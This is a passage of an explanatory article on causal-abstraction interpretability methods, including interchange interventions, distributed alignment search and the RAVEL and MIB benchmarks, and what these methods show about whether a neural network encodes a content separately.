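If the source is always the same as the base, the interventions change nothing, and IIA is the network's ordinary accuracy on the task.

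With other sources, the two measures can come apart. Suppose a researcher thinks that H1 alone carries B1 in the hand-built network. She draws the base and the source at random from the sixteen possible inputs and copies only H1. There are three cases:

- If the source's first pair matches, H1 becomes 0. The network registers "same", as the algorithm predicts, unless the base's first pair is (0, 1), because then H2 is still active. It is right three times in four.
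- If the source's first pair is (1, 0), H1 becomes 1 and the network always registers "different", which is right.
- If the source's first pair is (0, 1), H1 becomes 0. The network registers "different" only if the base's first pair is also (0, 1), so it is right one time in four.

The first case arises half the time and the others a quarter of the time each, so IIA is 11/16, or about 69 percent. The network's ordinary accuracy is 100 percent. A unit with no effect on the output would score 50 percent, because the network would still give the base's answer, which matches the algorithm's prediction half the time. H1 scores higher because it is part of the vehicle. Copying H1 and H2 together raises the score to 100 percent.

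IIA compares only outputs, while exact transformation compares all the variables in the algorithm. If an algorithm has several steps, a network could give the right final answer after an intervention even though an intermediate variable had the wrong value. Researchers can check for this by intervening on the later variables too. They can also test only a sample of input combinations, because large networks have too many to test them all. If a thousand random tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

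### What a perfect score establishes

If the network and the algorithm agree on every combination of base and source, the experimenter can say that, on these inputs, this part of the network plays the causal role that this variable plays in the algorithm. This is a stronger claim than saying that the network gets the right answers. A rival algorithm could compare A1 with A3, compare A2 with A4, and then compare the results. On inputs of 0 and 1, it gives the same answers as the original, because both output "yes" exactly when the number of 1s is even. But the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) both set every hidden unit to zero, and A1 equals A3 only in the first. No group of hidden units could therefore carry the rival's first comparison, so the rival is not a constructive abstraction of this network.

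But the claim depends on the inputs. If none of the test inputs has (0, 1) as its first pair, H2 is always 0, and copying H1 alone scores 100 percent. On those inputs, H1 plays the role of B1. With the full set of inputs, the same unit scores 69 percent, and we can see that it registers whether the first item is larger.

Even with a perfect score on inputs of 0 and 1, the correct grouping can fail on new inputs. For the pairs (0, 200) and (0, 1), the right answer is "yes" because the numbers within each pair differ. The gap between d1 and d2 is 199, and 0.99 × 201 is 198.99, so the output is 0.01 and the network answers "no". It makes this mistake whenever the numbers within each pair differ and one difference is more than 199 times the other.

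The claim also depends on the algorithm, and more than one algorithm can get a perfect score. The simplest computes the answer from the inputs in one step, with no variables in between, and it matches any network that does the task correctly. A perfect score for that algorithm would tell us nothing about what the network encodes along the way. Geiger and colleagues treat abstraction, after re-description if necessary, as something a network must satisfy to count as carrying out an algorithm, and they leave open which re-descriptions to allow. (With no limit on re-description, as Sutter and colleagues proved, nearly any algorithm would pass.)

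More detailed algorithms can pass as well. Suppose B1 had three values, "same", "first larger" and "second larger", and C treated the last two alike. The hand-built network would match this algorithm perfectly, with (1, 0) as "first larger" and (0, 1) as "second larger", even though the later units respond in the same way to both states. Geiger and colleagues mention a similar case from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, about a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecks because a target is crimson would be misleading, since it would also have pecked at scarlet. By the same reasoning, "different" describes what H1 and H2 contribute better than "first larger" does. IIA can't show this, because it is 100 percent for both algorithms. We have to exchange (1, 0) for (0, 1) and see that the answer never changes.

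## How does distributed alignment search find a content spread over many neurons?

In a trained network, unlike the hand-built one, nobody knows in advance which units or directions carry a content. Distributed alignment search (DAS) searches for them using interchange interventions that swap learned coordinates instead of whole units.

### Two units that mix two contents

Suppose a layer has two units whose activations on inputs a and b are a + b and a − b. Later units multiply these activations by 1.5 and 0.5 and add the results, so the network's output is 2a + b. We hypothesize that the network implements an algorithm that keeps a and b as separate variables, doubles a, and adds b.

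In the base input, a and b are both 1, so the activations are (2, 0) and the output is 3. In the source input, a and b are both −1, so the activations are (−2, 0) and the output is −3. If we change only a to its source value, the algorithm outputs 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1.

Copying the first unit from the source gives (−2, 0), which is the source's whole state. This changes both a and b, and the output is −3. Copying the second unit changes nothing, because it is 0 on both inputs. So no swap of whole units produces −1.

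We can instead split each vector into a part along the diagonal (1, 1) and a part at right angles to it. The base splits into (1, 1) + (1, −1), and the source splits into (−1, −1) + (−1, 1). Adding the source's diagonal part to the rest of the base gives (−1, −1) + (1, −1) = (0, −2). These are the activations for a = −1 and b = 1, so the swap changed a and left b unchanged. The output is −1, which matches the algorithm's output for these values.

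This works because the directions for a, (1, 1), and b, (1, −1), are perpendicular, like those for "same" and "red". If they were not perpendicular, no swap of this kind in these two units would separate a from b exactly.

An experimenter who didn't know the right direction would have to search for it, and one pair of inputs would not be enough. On the pair above, a swap along the wrong direction, (2, −1), also makes the output −1, although it leaves the activations at (−1.2, 1.6), which correspond to a = 0.2 and b = −1.4. A second source, with a = 1 and b = −1, distinguishes the two directions. It has the same a as the base, so swapping a should leave the output at 3. A swap along (1, 1) does so, but a swap along (2, −1) lowers the output to 0.

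*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS with a similar example. A network takes two truth values, written as 0 or 1, and rotates them by 20 degrees to get two activations. It outputs "true" if the activations add up to more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are true. Suppose the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, true). Giving the base the source's first truth value should change the output to "true". But copying the first unit brings the sum to only 1.54, so the output stays "false", and an experimenter who tested only whole units would reject a correct hypothesis. If we instead undo the rotation before the swap and restore it afterwards, the output is "true".

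### The procedure

In a large layer, nobody can find the right rotation by inspection, so DAS learns it from examples:

1. The experimenter chooses an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network, and the number of dimensions, k, that the variable's subspace will have. In a language model she also chooses a token, a word or piece of a word, because each layer has a separate activation vector for every token.
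2. She draws pairs of base and source inputs and runs the algorithm to find out what answer each swap should produce.
3. The computer runs the network on both inputs and rotates the two activation vectors.
4. It replaces the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotates the result back, and lets the rest of the network run.
5. It compares the network's output with the algorithm's answer and adjusts the rotation to make that answer more probable. It repeats this over many pairs.
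6. The experimenter fixes the rotation and measures IIA on pairs that she did not use in training.

We can write the rotation and swap as one formula. Let W be a matrix whose k columns are the directions that span the subspace, each of length one and all at right angles. Then

h_new = h_base + W Wᵀ (h_source − h_base).

Multiplying the difference between the source and the base by Wᵀ gives how much they differ along each of the k directions, and multiplying the result by W converts it back into changes in the units' activations. The part of the base's activations at right angles to the subspace stays the same. In the two-unit example, W has one column, (1, 1) divided by its length, √2. The source minus the base is (−4, 0), and multiplying this by W Wᵀ gives (−2, −2). Adding that to the base, (2, 0), gives (0, −2). If the algorithm has several variables, each gets its own subspace at right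 angles to the others, and each can take its value from a different source.

The loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce. For DAS it is usually the cross-entropy,

Loss(W) = − the sum, over pairs of base b and source s, of log P_W(y*(b, s)).

Here y*(b, s) is the algorithm's answer after the swap, and P_W is the probability that the network gives this answer after the corresponding swap in its activations. A pair adds about 0.11 to the loss if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. Gradient descent repeatedly calculates which small turn of the subspace would lower the loss and makes that turn.

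This training changes only the alignment map. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed, so the network can't learn to behave like the algorithm. But the map learns from the answers the experimenter wants, and it can have many adjustable numbers. Two directions in a layer of 512 units need only about a thousand numbers, while a full rotation of a vector with 4,096 entries is a matrix of 16.8 million. A map that large may fit its training pairs by exploiting coincidences in them, which is why the score on pairs not used in training matters.

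### Hierarchical equality in a trained network

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on networks that had learned hierarchical equality from examples. Each item was a list of random numbers instead of a 0 or a 1. The networks had three layers of 16 or 32 units and answered every question correctly, including questions about items that were not in the training data.

Geiger and colleagues compared three algorithms that all solve the task. The first, already described, computes a comparison for each pair. The second computes only the first pair's comparison as a separate step. The third stores the identity of the first item and does all the comparing at the end. For each algorithm, they trained rotations on 640,000 examples and made another 19,200 for testing.

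In the first layer, the algorithm with both comparisons reached an IIA of 100 percent, where chance is about 50. Each comparison had eight of the layer's sixteen dimensions in that run, so the two subspaces filled the layer. With one dimension each, the score was 88 percent. The algorithm that stores the first item's identity did not score above 55 percent in any layer. This failure supports the positive result, because DAS could not make that algorithm fit even with the same network and the same freedom to rotate.

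The scores for both comparisons were much lower in the second layer, at 67 percent or less, and close to chance in the third. That is what one would expect if the network makes the comparisons early and then combines them, since the later layers would no longer need to keep them apart. (All of these figures are the best of three runs, measured on the training examples, though Geiger and colleagues also tracked accuracy on the test examples.)

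A baseline method slid a window along the layer and tested each group of neighboring whole units. The best group scored 60 percent for the algorithm with both comparisons. Replacing the learned rotation with the closest assignment of whole units scored 73 percent, so the window search missed a better grouping. The best possible score for whole units is unknown, because there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 units out of 32. DAS avoids searching through these groupings and took about eight minutes.

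Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks that answered at chance. The score stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. They conclude that DAS cannot construct entirely new behavior from random structure. The rise in larger networks is less reassuring, because modern language models have very large layers.

In a second experiment, on the language model BERT, DAS scored 100 percent for an algorithm that computes whether one word entails another. But the subspace it found held the identities of the two words.

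### Boundless DAS and the price task

DAS leaves the experimenter to choose the size of the subspace, and a layer with 1,024 dimensions offers 1,024 sizes to try. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the rotation. It puts the rotated coordinates in a fixed order and learns a boundary, b, that marks where a variable's subspace ends. During training the boundary is soft. Coordinate number j takes a share m_j of its value from the source and the rest from the base, where, near the boundary,

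m_j = 1 / (1 + e^((j − b)/β)).

The number β starts at 50 and shrinks to 0.1. If the boundary is at 100, coordinates 90 and 110 start with shares of 0.55 and 0.45, so the gradient indicates whether moving the boundary would help. By the end, the shares are 1 and 0, and the intervention is an ordinary swap.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, an early instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as $2.50 and $7.50, and then gave the item's price. Alpaca answered correctly about 85 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues say they mostly struggled to find tasks with an intermediate step that open models of that size could do well in 2023.

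Suppose the base has the limits 2.50 and 7.50 and a price of 1.50, and the source has the limits 3.50 and 8.50 and a price of 9.50. The answer to both is "no", since the base price is too low and the source price is too high. One algorithm has a variable for whether the price is above the lower limit. If we give the base the source's value for this variable, the algorithm outputs "yes", even though 1.50 is below the lower limit. As in the addition example, this output is wrong for both inputs.

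For each of four algorithms, Wu and colleagues trained on 20,000 examples and tested on 1,000 others. They searched seven layers and a range of tokens, with three runs each, and reported the best result.

| Variable in the algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Price is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| Price is above the lower limit; price is below the upper limit | 86% | about 50% |
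| Midpoint between the limits | 70% | about 60% |
| The two limits themselves | 72% | about 60% |

Picking the best layer, token and run inflates all four scores, but the same selection applied to every algorithm, so it can't easily explain the gap between the two limit checks and the other two algorithms. The limit checks are not really alternatives to each other, since checking both limits includes checking the lower one. IIA can exceed Alpaca's 85 percent accuracy because a swap sometimes moves the model from a state that produces a mistake to one that doesn't. In the successful runs, each variable needed only 5 to 10 percent of the layer's dimensions.

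Wu and colleagues then checked whether the subspaces kept their roles when the prompts changed. A rotation trained with the limits 5.49 and 8.49 scored 94 percent with those limits and 95 percent with the limits 2.51 and 5.51. The algorithm with both limit checks scored 83 percent when they put irrelevant sentences such as "Kiwis fly in their dreams." in front of the prompt, and 83 percent when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". The last result is good evidence that the subspaces carry something about the price, because a subspace that merely pushed the output towards the word "yes" should have failed.

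Wu and colleagues also tried Boundless DAS on the first layer of a language model with random weights. Its scores ranged from 0 to 69 percent, while always giving the most common answer would score 66 percent. The search could find a subspace that pushed the output towards "dog" and "give". But the scores fell to zero on all the robustness checks and when they moved the learned rotation to another random model. So a search through a large model can find accidental structure that affects the output, and testing on changed prompts can show that the structure is accidental.

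### How well does DAS do now?

These early studies used different tasks and scores, which made it hard to compare DAS with other methods. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to make such comparisons easier. One of its two tracks tests whether a method can locate a given variable of an algorithm in a language model. The benchmark uses fixed pairs of base and source inputs, leaves out inputs that the model gets wrong, and keeps some test data private.

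Different hypotheses predict different answers for these pairs. In a multiple-choice question, for example, a model might encode both the position of the right answer, such as fourth, and its letter, such as D. Mueller and colleagues vary the letters as well as the order of the answers. If a swap changes the position, the model should give whichever letter the base question has at the source's position. If it changes the letter, the model should give the source's letter, wherever that letter appears in the base question.

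A task about cities comes closest to testing whether one content can change alone. Its variables are a city's continent, country and language. If an experimenter swaps the continent of Paris for that of a city in Asia, the model should change its answer about the continent but not about the country. Half the base prompts ask about the swapped attribute and half ask about another, so a method that changes every attribute at once can score only about 50 percent.

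The table gives results from Mueller and colleagues for Llama-3.1 8B. Each entry is the average IIA over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to represent activations as combinations of a few directions from a long list, without using the algorithm. For both units and these directions, training selects which ones to swap.

| Variable | DAS | Selected units | Selected autoencoder directions | Whole vector |
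|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
| Carry in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the highest score in every row, and autoencoder directions do no better than ordinary units. Mueller and colleagues aren't surprised by DAS's higher scores, because it is the only method here that uses the algorithm to help build its directions. But its scores for country and language are not far above what a method would get by changing everything at once. The linear subspaces it found separate these attributes only partially.

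Newer methods have narrowed or reversed DAS's lead on some of these variables. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition that used the benchmark. The only team in this track added non-linear steps to DAS, which raised the average for country from 58 to 70 percent and for language from 63 to 72 percent. However, Arad and colleagues caution that Sutter and colleagues' objection applies to maps this flexible.

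A method in *From Directions to Regions* (2026) learns its features from the local geometry of the activations, without using the algorithm. It then uses the benchmark's variable only to choose among them. It did better than DAS on the continent variable, and on Llama it came within two points of DAS on the other variables tested, which came from the city and multiple-choice tasks. These results are encouraging for the interventionist proposal because the method gives the experimenter less freedom to shape a direction to fit the hypothesis.

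DAS is also slow when nobody knows which layer or token to search, because each candidate needs its own training run. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) first record how swaps at many places in the network change its output. They match these changes to the ones the algorithm predicts, then run DAS only at the most promising places. On the multiple-choice task, this took about a twentieth of the time of a full DAS search, with similar accuracy. Without DAS, their method came within 3.5 percentage points of the full search's accuracy.

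Researchers still use DAS to test new hypotheses. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), for example, uses it to test whether models represent differences in number and in unit separately when they compare quantities. Some studies now include controls for the search itself. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) compares a new method with DAS using subspaces of the same size, and includes a random subspace of that size as a lower baseline. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026), a study of syntax, pairs each intervention with a control trained on the same sentence pairs with the labels flipped. If the control worked just as well, success with the correct labels would be weak evidence about the model.

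The carry in addition remains a difficult case. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, the base is 17 + 25, which requires carrying a one, and the source is 30 + 47, which doesn't. Replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32. On Gemma-2, a smaller model than Llama, DAS averaged 31 percent, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance, and selecting whole units did slightly better. They suggest that the models may have no carry variable or may represent it non-linearly. One of the non-linear variants in the competition averaged 53 percent on Llama's carry, compared with 54 for ordinary DAS.

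*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports an even clearer failure with Boundless DAS. The experimenters used four-digit problems in which swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. They trained separate interventions for two versions of a model, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with full post-training. On new problems, the swap produced the exact predicted answer 1.6 percent of the time in the fine-tuned version and 12.5 percent in the fully post-trained version. The rates were also low, at 3.1 and 9.4 percent, on the problems used to choose among training runs.

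## When do interventions show two contents rather than one?

When a swap produces the predicted answer, the experimenter has found a vehicle for the content she was looking for, but that vehicle may carry other contents too. For example, copying the whole activation vector for Tokyo into a prompt about Paris might well make the model answer that Paris is in Asia, but it might also make the model answer that Paris is in Japan and that its inhabitants speak Japanese. To show that the continent has its own vehicle, she has to change the model's answer about the continent without changing its answers about the country and the language.

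### Setting one variable without disturbing another

Under Woodward's condition of independent fixability, the variables in a causal model are distinct in the way the model requires only if interventions could in principle produce any combination of the values that each could have individually. Total cholesterol, LDL and HDL fail this condition. If LDL is 130 and HDL is 50, their total is 180, and no intervention could raise the total to 250 without changing LDL or HDL.

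For contents in a network, the condition applies to the vehicles, the states that carry those contents. No city could be in both Japan and Europe, but a network might have one state that makes it answer "Japan" and another that makes it answer "Europe". An experimenter could then fix the two contents independently, even though the facts they represent can't vary independently.

In their theory of causal abstraction, Geiger and colleagues give a formal counterpart of this condition. They start with hard interventions, which set variables to constants. Write x ∘ y for setting X to x and then setting Y to y. Hard interventions obey two laws:

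- If X and Y are different variables, x ∘ y = y ∘ x, so the order makes no difference.
- If X and Y are the same variable, x ∘ y = y, so the later setting cancels the earlier one.

An intervention algebra is a set of operations that obeys the same laws as hard interventions. Geiger and colleagues prove that such operations behave like hard interventions on some set of variables, even if nobody originally described the system using those variables.

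The digits of a whole number can count as separate variables even when a single variable stores the number. Suppose that variable holds 472. Setting the last digit to 5 and the first digit to 1 gives 175 in either order. Setting the last digit to 5 and then to 8 has the same effect as just setting it to 8, because the later setting replaces the earlier one. An operation that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 breaks this second law, because doing it twice restores the original value.

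Geiger and colleagues propose calling variables "modular features" if some invertible re-description of the network gives access to them and interventions on them form such an algebra. Perpendicular directions qualify. In the earlier two-unit example, an experimenter can set the positions along the "same" and "red" directions in either order, and setting one does not change the other.

These laws are easy to satisfy if the experimenter can re-describe the network however she likes. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the task with two pairs of items. The circuit computes two values: D1, which is whether the first pair matches, and D2, which is the final answer. It computes D2 directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. No part of the circuit registers whether the second pair matches.

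But the second pair matches exactly when D1 equals D2. An experimenter can therefore change "the second pair matches" alone by changing D2, and change "the first pair matches" alone by changing D1 and D2 together. She can set the two comparisons in either order, and the output is always what the original algorithm would produce. Yet the output depends only on D2. D1 has no effect on it, and the second comparison is only a relation between D1 and D2.

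Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that a circuit like this carries out the algorithm, but they acknowledge the widespread intuition that it doesn't really do so. If the intuition is right, independent fixability is necessary for two contents but not sufficient. A rotation could not produce this result, because whether two values agree is not a linear function of them.

### Changing a city's country and keeping its language

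*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests whether an intervention meant to change one content leaves others unchanged. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of the 3,552 cities, for example, has a country, a language, a latitude, a longitude, a time zone and a continent. The tests mostly use facts that the model already gets right.

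Suppose the base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city". The experimenter replaces the base prompt's activations with the source prompt's in one subspace, at the last token of the city's name. If the model now answers "Asia", the subspace affects which continent the model gives. She then makes the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". If the subspace carries only the continent, the model should still answer "French".

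The benchmark has a score for each part of the test:

- Cause is the share of swaps after which the targeted attribute takes the source's value.
- Iso, short for isolation, is the share of swaps after which another attribute keeps the base's value, averaged over the other attributes.

The overall score, Disentangle, is the average of Cause and Iso. A score near 50 percent is no evidence of separation. A swap that changed every attribute would score 50 percent overall, with 100 percent on Cause and 0 on Iso. A swap that changed nothing would also score 50 percent if the model's ordinary answers were all correct.

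Ordinary DAS trains its subspace only to change the target. Huang and colleagues introduced a multi-task version, which also penalizes changes to the other attributes:

Loss = Loss for Cause + the average, over the other attributes, of the loss for Iso.

They tested eight methods on Llama2-7B, a language model with 32 layers, and reported the best layer for each. The table gives the overall scores in percent, first for entities and then for prompt wordings that were not in the training data.

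| Method | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected units | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Selected units, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Principal components are the directions in which activations vary most. The adversarial probe looks for a subspace whose removal stops a classifier from predicting the attribute. Neither these methods nor the autoencoder are trained on the answers that swaps should produce. A further disadvantage of the autoencoder is that it reconstructs activations imperfectly, so it may change more than the experimenter intended.

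Even the best scores are only moderately above 50 percent, but the improvement from DAS to multi-task DAS is informative because both methods search the same activations for linear subspaces. With ordinary DAS, swapping the subspace for a city's continent also changed its time zone 62 percent of the time. Multi-task training greatly reduced such side effects. So when DAS finds a subspace that mixes two contents, there may still be a cleaner one that training on Cause alone does not favor. Larger subspaces generally raised Cause and lowered Iso, so searching for the strongest effect also tends to select a subspace that includes other contents.

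Huang and colleagues trained five methods with labels for the attributes or for the results of swaps, and none of the five could separate certain pairs of attributes. Changing a city's country tended to change its language, and changing its latitude tended to change its longitude. Language and continent were separable. Latitude and longitude are less closely correlated than country and time zone, so correlation can't be the whole explanation. These failures are evidence of shared vehicles, but not proof, because the experiments covered only the last token of each name, and Huang and colleagues note that an attribute could be spread over several tokens or layers.

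Separation also depended on the layer. For a city's country, multi-task DAS had a fairly high Cause score from layer 8 onwards, but its Iso score rose from about 50 percent at layer 8 to 80 percent at layer 16. An experimenter who tested only layer 8 could change the country but would find it poorly separated from the city's other attributes. Anyone who claims that a network encodes a content individually therefore has to specify where in the network it does so.

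RAVEL requires a swap that changes one content to leave the others unchanged, even those that depend on it. If a swap changes a city's country from France to Japan, the continent must remain Europe. A model that looked up the country and correctly inferred the continent from it would therefore fail. Egan's example of the unplugged phone suggests that such changes shouldn't count against separate encoding. To test whether the model infers the continent from the country or encodes both in a shared vehicle, an experimenter could swap the country in an early layer and hold the continent's state at its base value in a later one. If the model then answered "Japan" and "Europe", the continent would have changed in the original swap only because a later step computed it from the country.

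### Later results on the same test

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to decide where to make the swap. This network receives a description such as "the country of a city" and the model's activations on both prompts, then chooses the tokens and a 128-dimensional subspace. The method achieved the best RAVEL results at the time on Llama3-8B, and training a separate version for each type of entity improved them further.

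Because the choice of subspace depends on the prompts, the subspace can differ from one pair of prompts to the next, which makes a high score weaker evidence for a single vehicle with a fixed location. If the network choosing the subspace had access to which attribute the base prompt asks about, it could make a swap only when the question concerned the target. The other attributes would then keep their values because no swap had been made. Sun and colleagues mask the base prompt to prevent such trivial solutions. Any isolation test requires the experimenter to make the same change whatever she then asks the model.

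*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a version of RAVEL. The best supervised method on it, multi-task DAS with a learned choice of directions, scored 87 percent. Huang and colleagues reported a much lower 60 to 66 percent, but the figures aren't directly comparable because *SAEBench* uses only selected entities and attributes. *C²R* (2026) described a training method that makes autoencoders less likely to split one property among several directions. Its RAVEL score was about the same as an ordinary autoencoder's, so reducing this splitting did not make the attributes easier to change separately.

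The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues includes a city task, which is RAVEL rewritten as a causal model. In their tests on Gemma-2 2B, DAS reached high accuracy for country in the middle layers, while swapping the whole vector failed to isolate country.

### A vehicle that turned out to have parts

An isolation test can only check the contents the experimenter thought to list, so the vehicle she finds may still divide into smaller vehicles with their own contents. This happened in the second experiment in the paper that introduced DAS.

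Geiger and colleagues gave BERT pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" in the first and "car" in the second, and had it judge whether the first sentence makes the second true. The word in the second sentence was always more general or more specific than the one in the first, and in about half the pairs a "not" reversed the answer. For example, if a man is in a taxi, he must be in a car, but if people are not playing sitars, it doesn't follow that they are not playing instruments.

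The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and one for whether the sentences contain a "not". Geiger and colleagues trained BERT until it answered every question correctly, then searched for these two variables in the layer 9 vector that the model uses for its final judgment. When they assigned 256 of the layer's 768 dimensions to each variable, the model's answers after swaps matched the algorithm's 100 percent of the time.

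Geiger and colleagues next kept the first rotation fixed and trained a second inside the entailment subspace to look for the identity of a single word. Swapping this smaller part of the subspace gave the predicted answer in 97 to 98 percent of cases. They conclude that the apparent entailment variable was a "data structure" that held two words.

The original test could not distinguish a subspace that holds both words from one that holds a single yes-or-no value for entailment. In an invented example, the base words are "dog" and "mammal", where the first entails the second, and the source words are "instrument" and "sitar", where it doesn't. If the subspace holds both words, the swap replaces both, later layers compare "instrument" with "sitar", and the output is "no". The output would also be "no" if the swap had replaced only a yes-or-no value.

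Now suppose the source words are "toy poodle" and "poodle". The first word entails the second in both the base and the source, so swapping a yes-or-no value would change nothing. But swapping only the second word pairs "dog" with "poodle" and changes the answer to "no", which a single entailment value could not do.

In BERT's layer 9, the contents that can be changed separately concern the individual words, and later layers can work out the entailment relation from them. The algorithm's variable still predicts what happens when the whole subspace changes. A score of 100 percent shows that something in the network plays the variable's role, but not that it is the smallest thing an experimenter could change.

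Geiger and colleagues ran the same second search on the network trained on hierarchical equality and got a different result. They looked for the identity of the first item inside the subspace for whether the first pair matches. The score was 50 or 51 percent in every configuration, which is chance. Judging by this search, the network had kept the relation and discarded the items, so the relation was the unit of content.

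Both conclusions have limits. Like the earlier DAS scores, these scores are the best of three runs on training examples. The negative result on equality rules out one division that a linear method could have found, but the vehicle might divide another way, as the hand-built network's "different" state divides into "first larger" and "second larger".

The positive result on entailment shows that the subspace has a part for each word, but it may not show that these parts hold the words' identities. Since one word in every pair was more general than the other, BERT could have answered correctly by storing only how general each word was. In the invented example, it would give the right answer after every swap if the parts ranked "poodle" as less general than "dog" and "dog" as less general than "mammal". This explanation involves the same number of vehicles as Geiger and colleagues' explanation,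 but gives them different contents.

### Three directions in a plane

So far, two contents have either come apart or resisted. When a layer represents more contents than it has dimensions, separation becomes a matter of degree. The simplest case is Shi and colleagues' arrangement of three directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. As coordinates, they are

u1 = (1, 0), u2 = (−½, √3/2), u3 = (−½, −√3/2).

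Each content's reading is again the vector's component along that content's direction, but negative values now stay negative. Any two of the directions are 120° apart, and cos 120° = −0.5, so shifting the activations by 1 along u1 raises the first reading by 1 and lowers the other two by 0.5 each.

The order of interventions now matters. Suppose every reading starts at zero, and the experimenter sets a reading by moving along its own direction. Setting the first reading to 1 and then the second to 1 leaves the three readings at 0.25, 1 and −1.25. The reverse order leaves them at 1, 0.25 and −1.25. In both cases, the second intervention changes the reading that was set first, which breaks the first law of an intervention algebra.

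No movement can change one reading while holding the other two fixed. The three directions add up to zero, so the three readings do too. If the experimenter raises the first reading by 1 and holds the second fixed, the third falls by 1. Moving along u1 instead splits that fall between the other two readings. Independent fixability fails here, as it does with total cholesterol, because any two of the values determine the third.

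With more dimensions, the disturbance can be spread thinly. Suppose there are n directions of length one in a space of d dimensions, and the experimenter shifts the activations by 1 along one of them. Square the resulting change in each other reading and add up the squares. Averaged over the choice of direction, this sum is at least

n/d − 1.

This is a form of the Welch bound, a standard inequality. For three directions in a plane, the bound is ½, which is exactly 0.5² + 0.5². The autoencoder that Huang and colleagues trained had 16,384 directions for 4,096 dimensions, so the sum of squared changes would be at least 3. If that sum is spread evenly over the other 16,383 readings, each changes by only about 0.014.

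Changes of that size would not affect a later unit that responds only to large readings, but they might affect one that adds up thousands of small readings. The measured isolation also depends on the score. RAVEL records only whether the model's answer changed, so a swap that lowered confidence in "French" without changing the answer would count as perfect isolation.

The limit on the number of contents applies when each content is read along a direction. Three contents that are each either present or absent could share a single line if they added 1, 2 and 4 to the activation. A total of 5 would mean that the first and third were present, and an experimenter could change any one of the three alone. But the network would have trouble using this code, because the first content alternates between absent and present as the total goes from 0 to 7. Reproducing that pattern takes more than one ReLU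 unit.

### Properties that always occur together

Suppose that in every test picture the red shapes are the squares, and an experimenter finds a subspace that affects how a network classifies the pictures. She writes two algorithms that are identical except that one has a variable for "red" where the other has a variable for "square". The two variables have the same value on every input, so any source input she chooses supplies the same value to both algorithms, and they predict the same answer. Their IIA must therefore be equal, however many swaps she makes. Training DAS on one algorithm rather than the other would not help her tell them apart, because the training examples would be identical.

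Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar uncertainty about a child who succeeds at hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. One of her internal states might represent that two faces have the same expression, or that two things of any kind are the same, and the tests with shapes and faces are consistent with either. If she fails when arrows replace the faces, even though she can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, they would conclude that the state represents, at best, sameness within some limited domain.

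An intervention can still distinguish properties that coincide on every input if the network uses them differently. In a test with only French, Japanese and Egyptian cities, for example, each country is paired with a different continent. If a swap from Tokyo to Paris makes the model answer "Japan" for the country and "Europe" for the continent, the swap has separated country from continent. "Red" and "square" were indistinguishable because they also had the same predicted effect on the output.

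An intervention can show that a network has two vehicles without showing that it has two contents. A triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles. Suppose a network receives a triangle's side lengths and angles, and has two hidden units that are both active for equilateral triangles and inactive for all others. It outputs "equilateral" only if both units are active. If an experimenter starts with an equilateral triangle and sets either unit to its value for a non-equilateral triangle, the output changes to "not equilateral", while the other unit stays the same.

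The units are therefore separate vehicles. But one could respond to the sides and the other to the angles, or both could respond to the sides, in which case the network would hold the same content twice. Swaps between real triangles have the same results in both cases. To distinguish them, the experimenter could enter equal sides with unequal angles. No triangle has these measurements, but the network can still process the numbers. If only one unit became active, the two units would have different contents.

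## Can an intervention report a content that is absent or miss one that is present?

A swap inside a network can create an unnatural state without anyone noticing, whereas an experimenter who enters equal sides with unequal angles knows that no triangle has those measurements. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show that such a swap can have exactly the predicted effect even if the changed part of the network normally plays no role in the task, which they call an interpretability illusion.

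### Two idle directions that work when combined

Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 1 when a content is present and −1 when it is absent, but nothing later in the network depends on it. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction causally disconnected. The second, which they call dormant, is always 0 when the network runs normally, but any other value would change the output.

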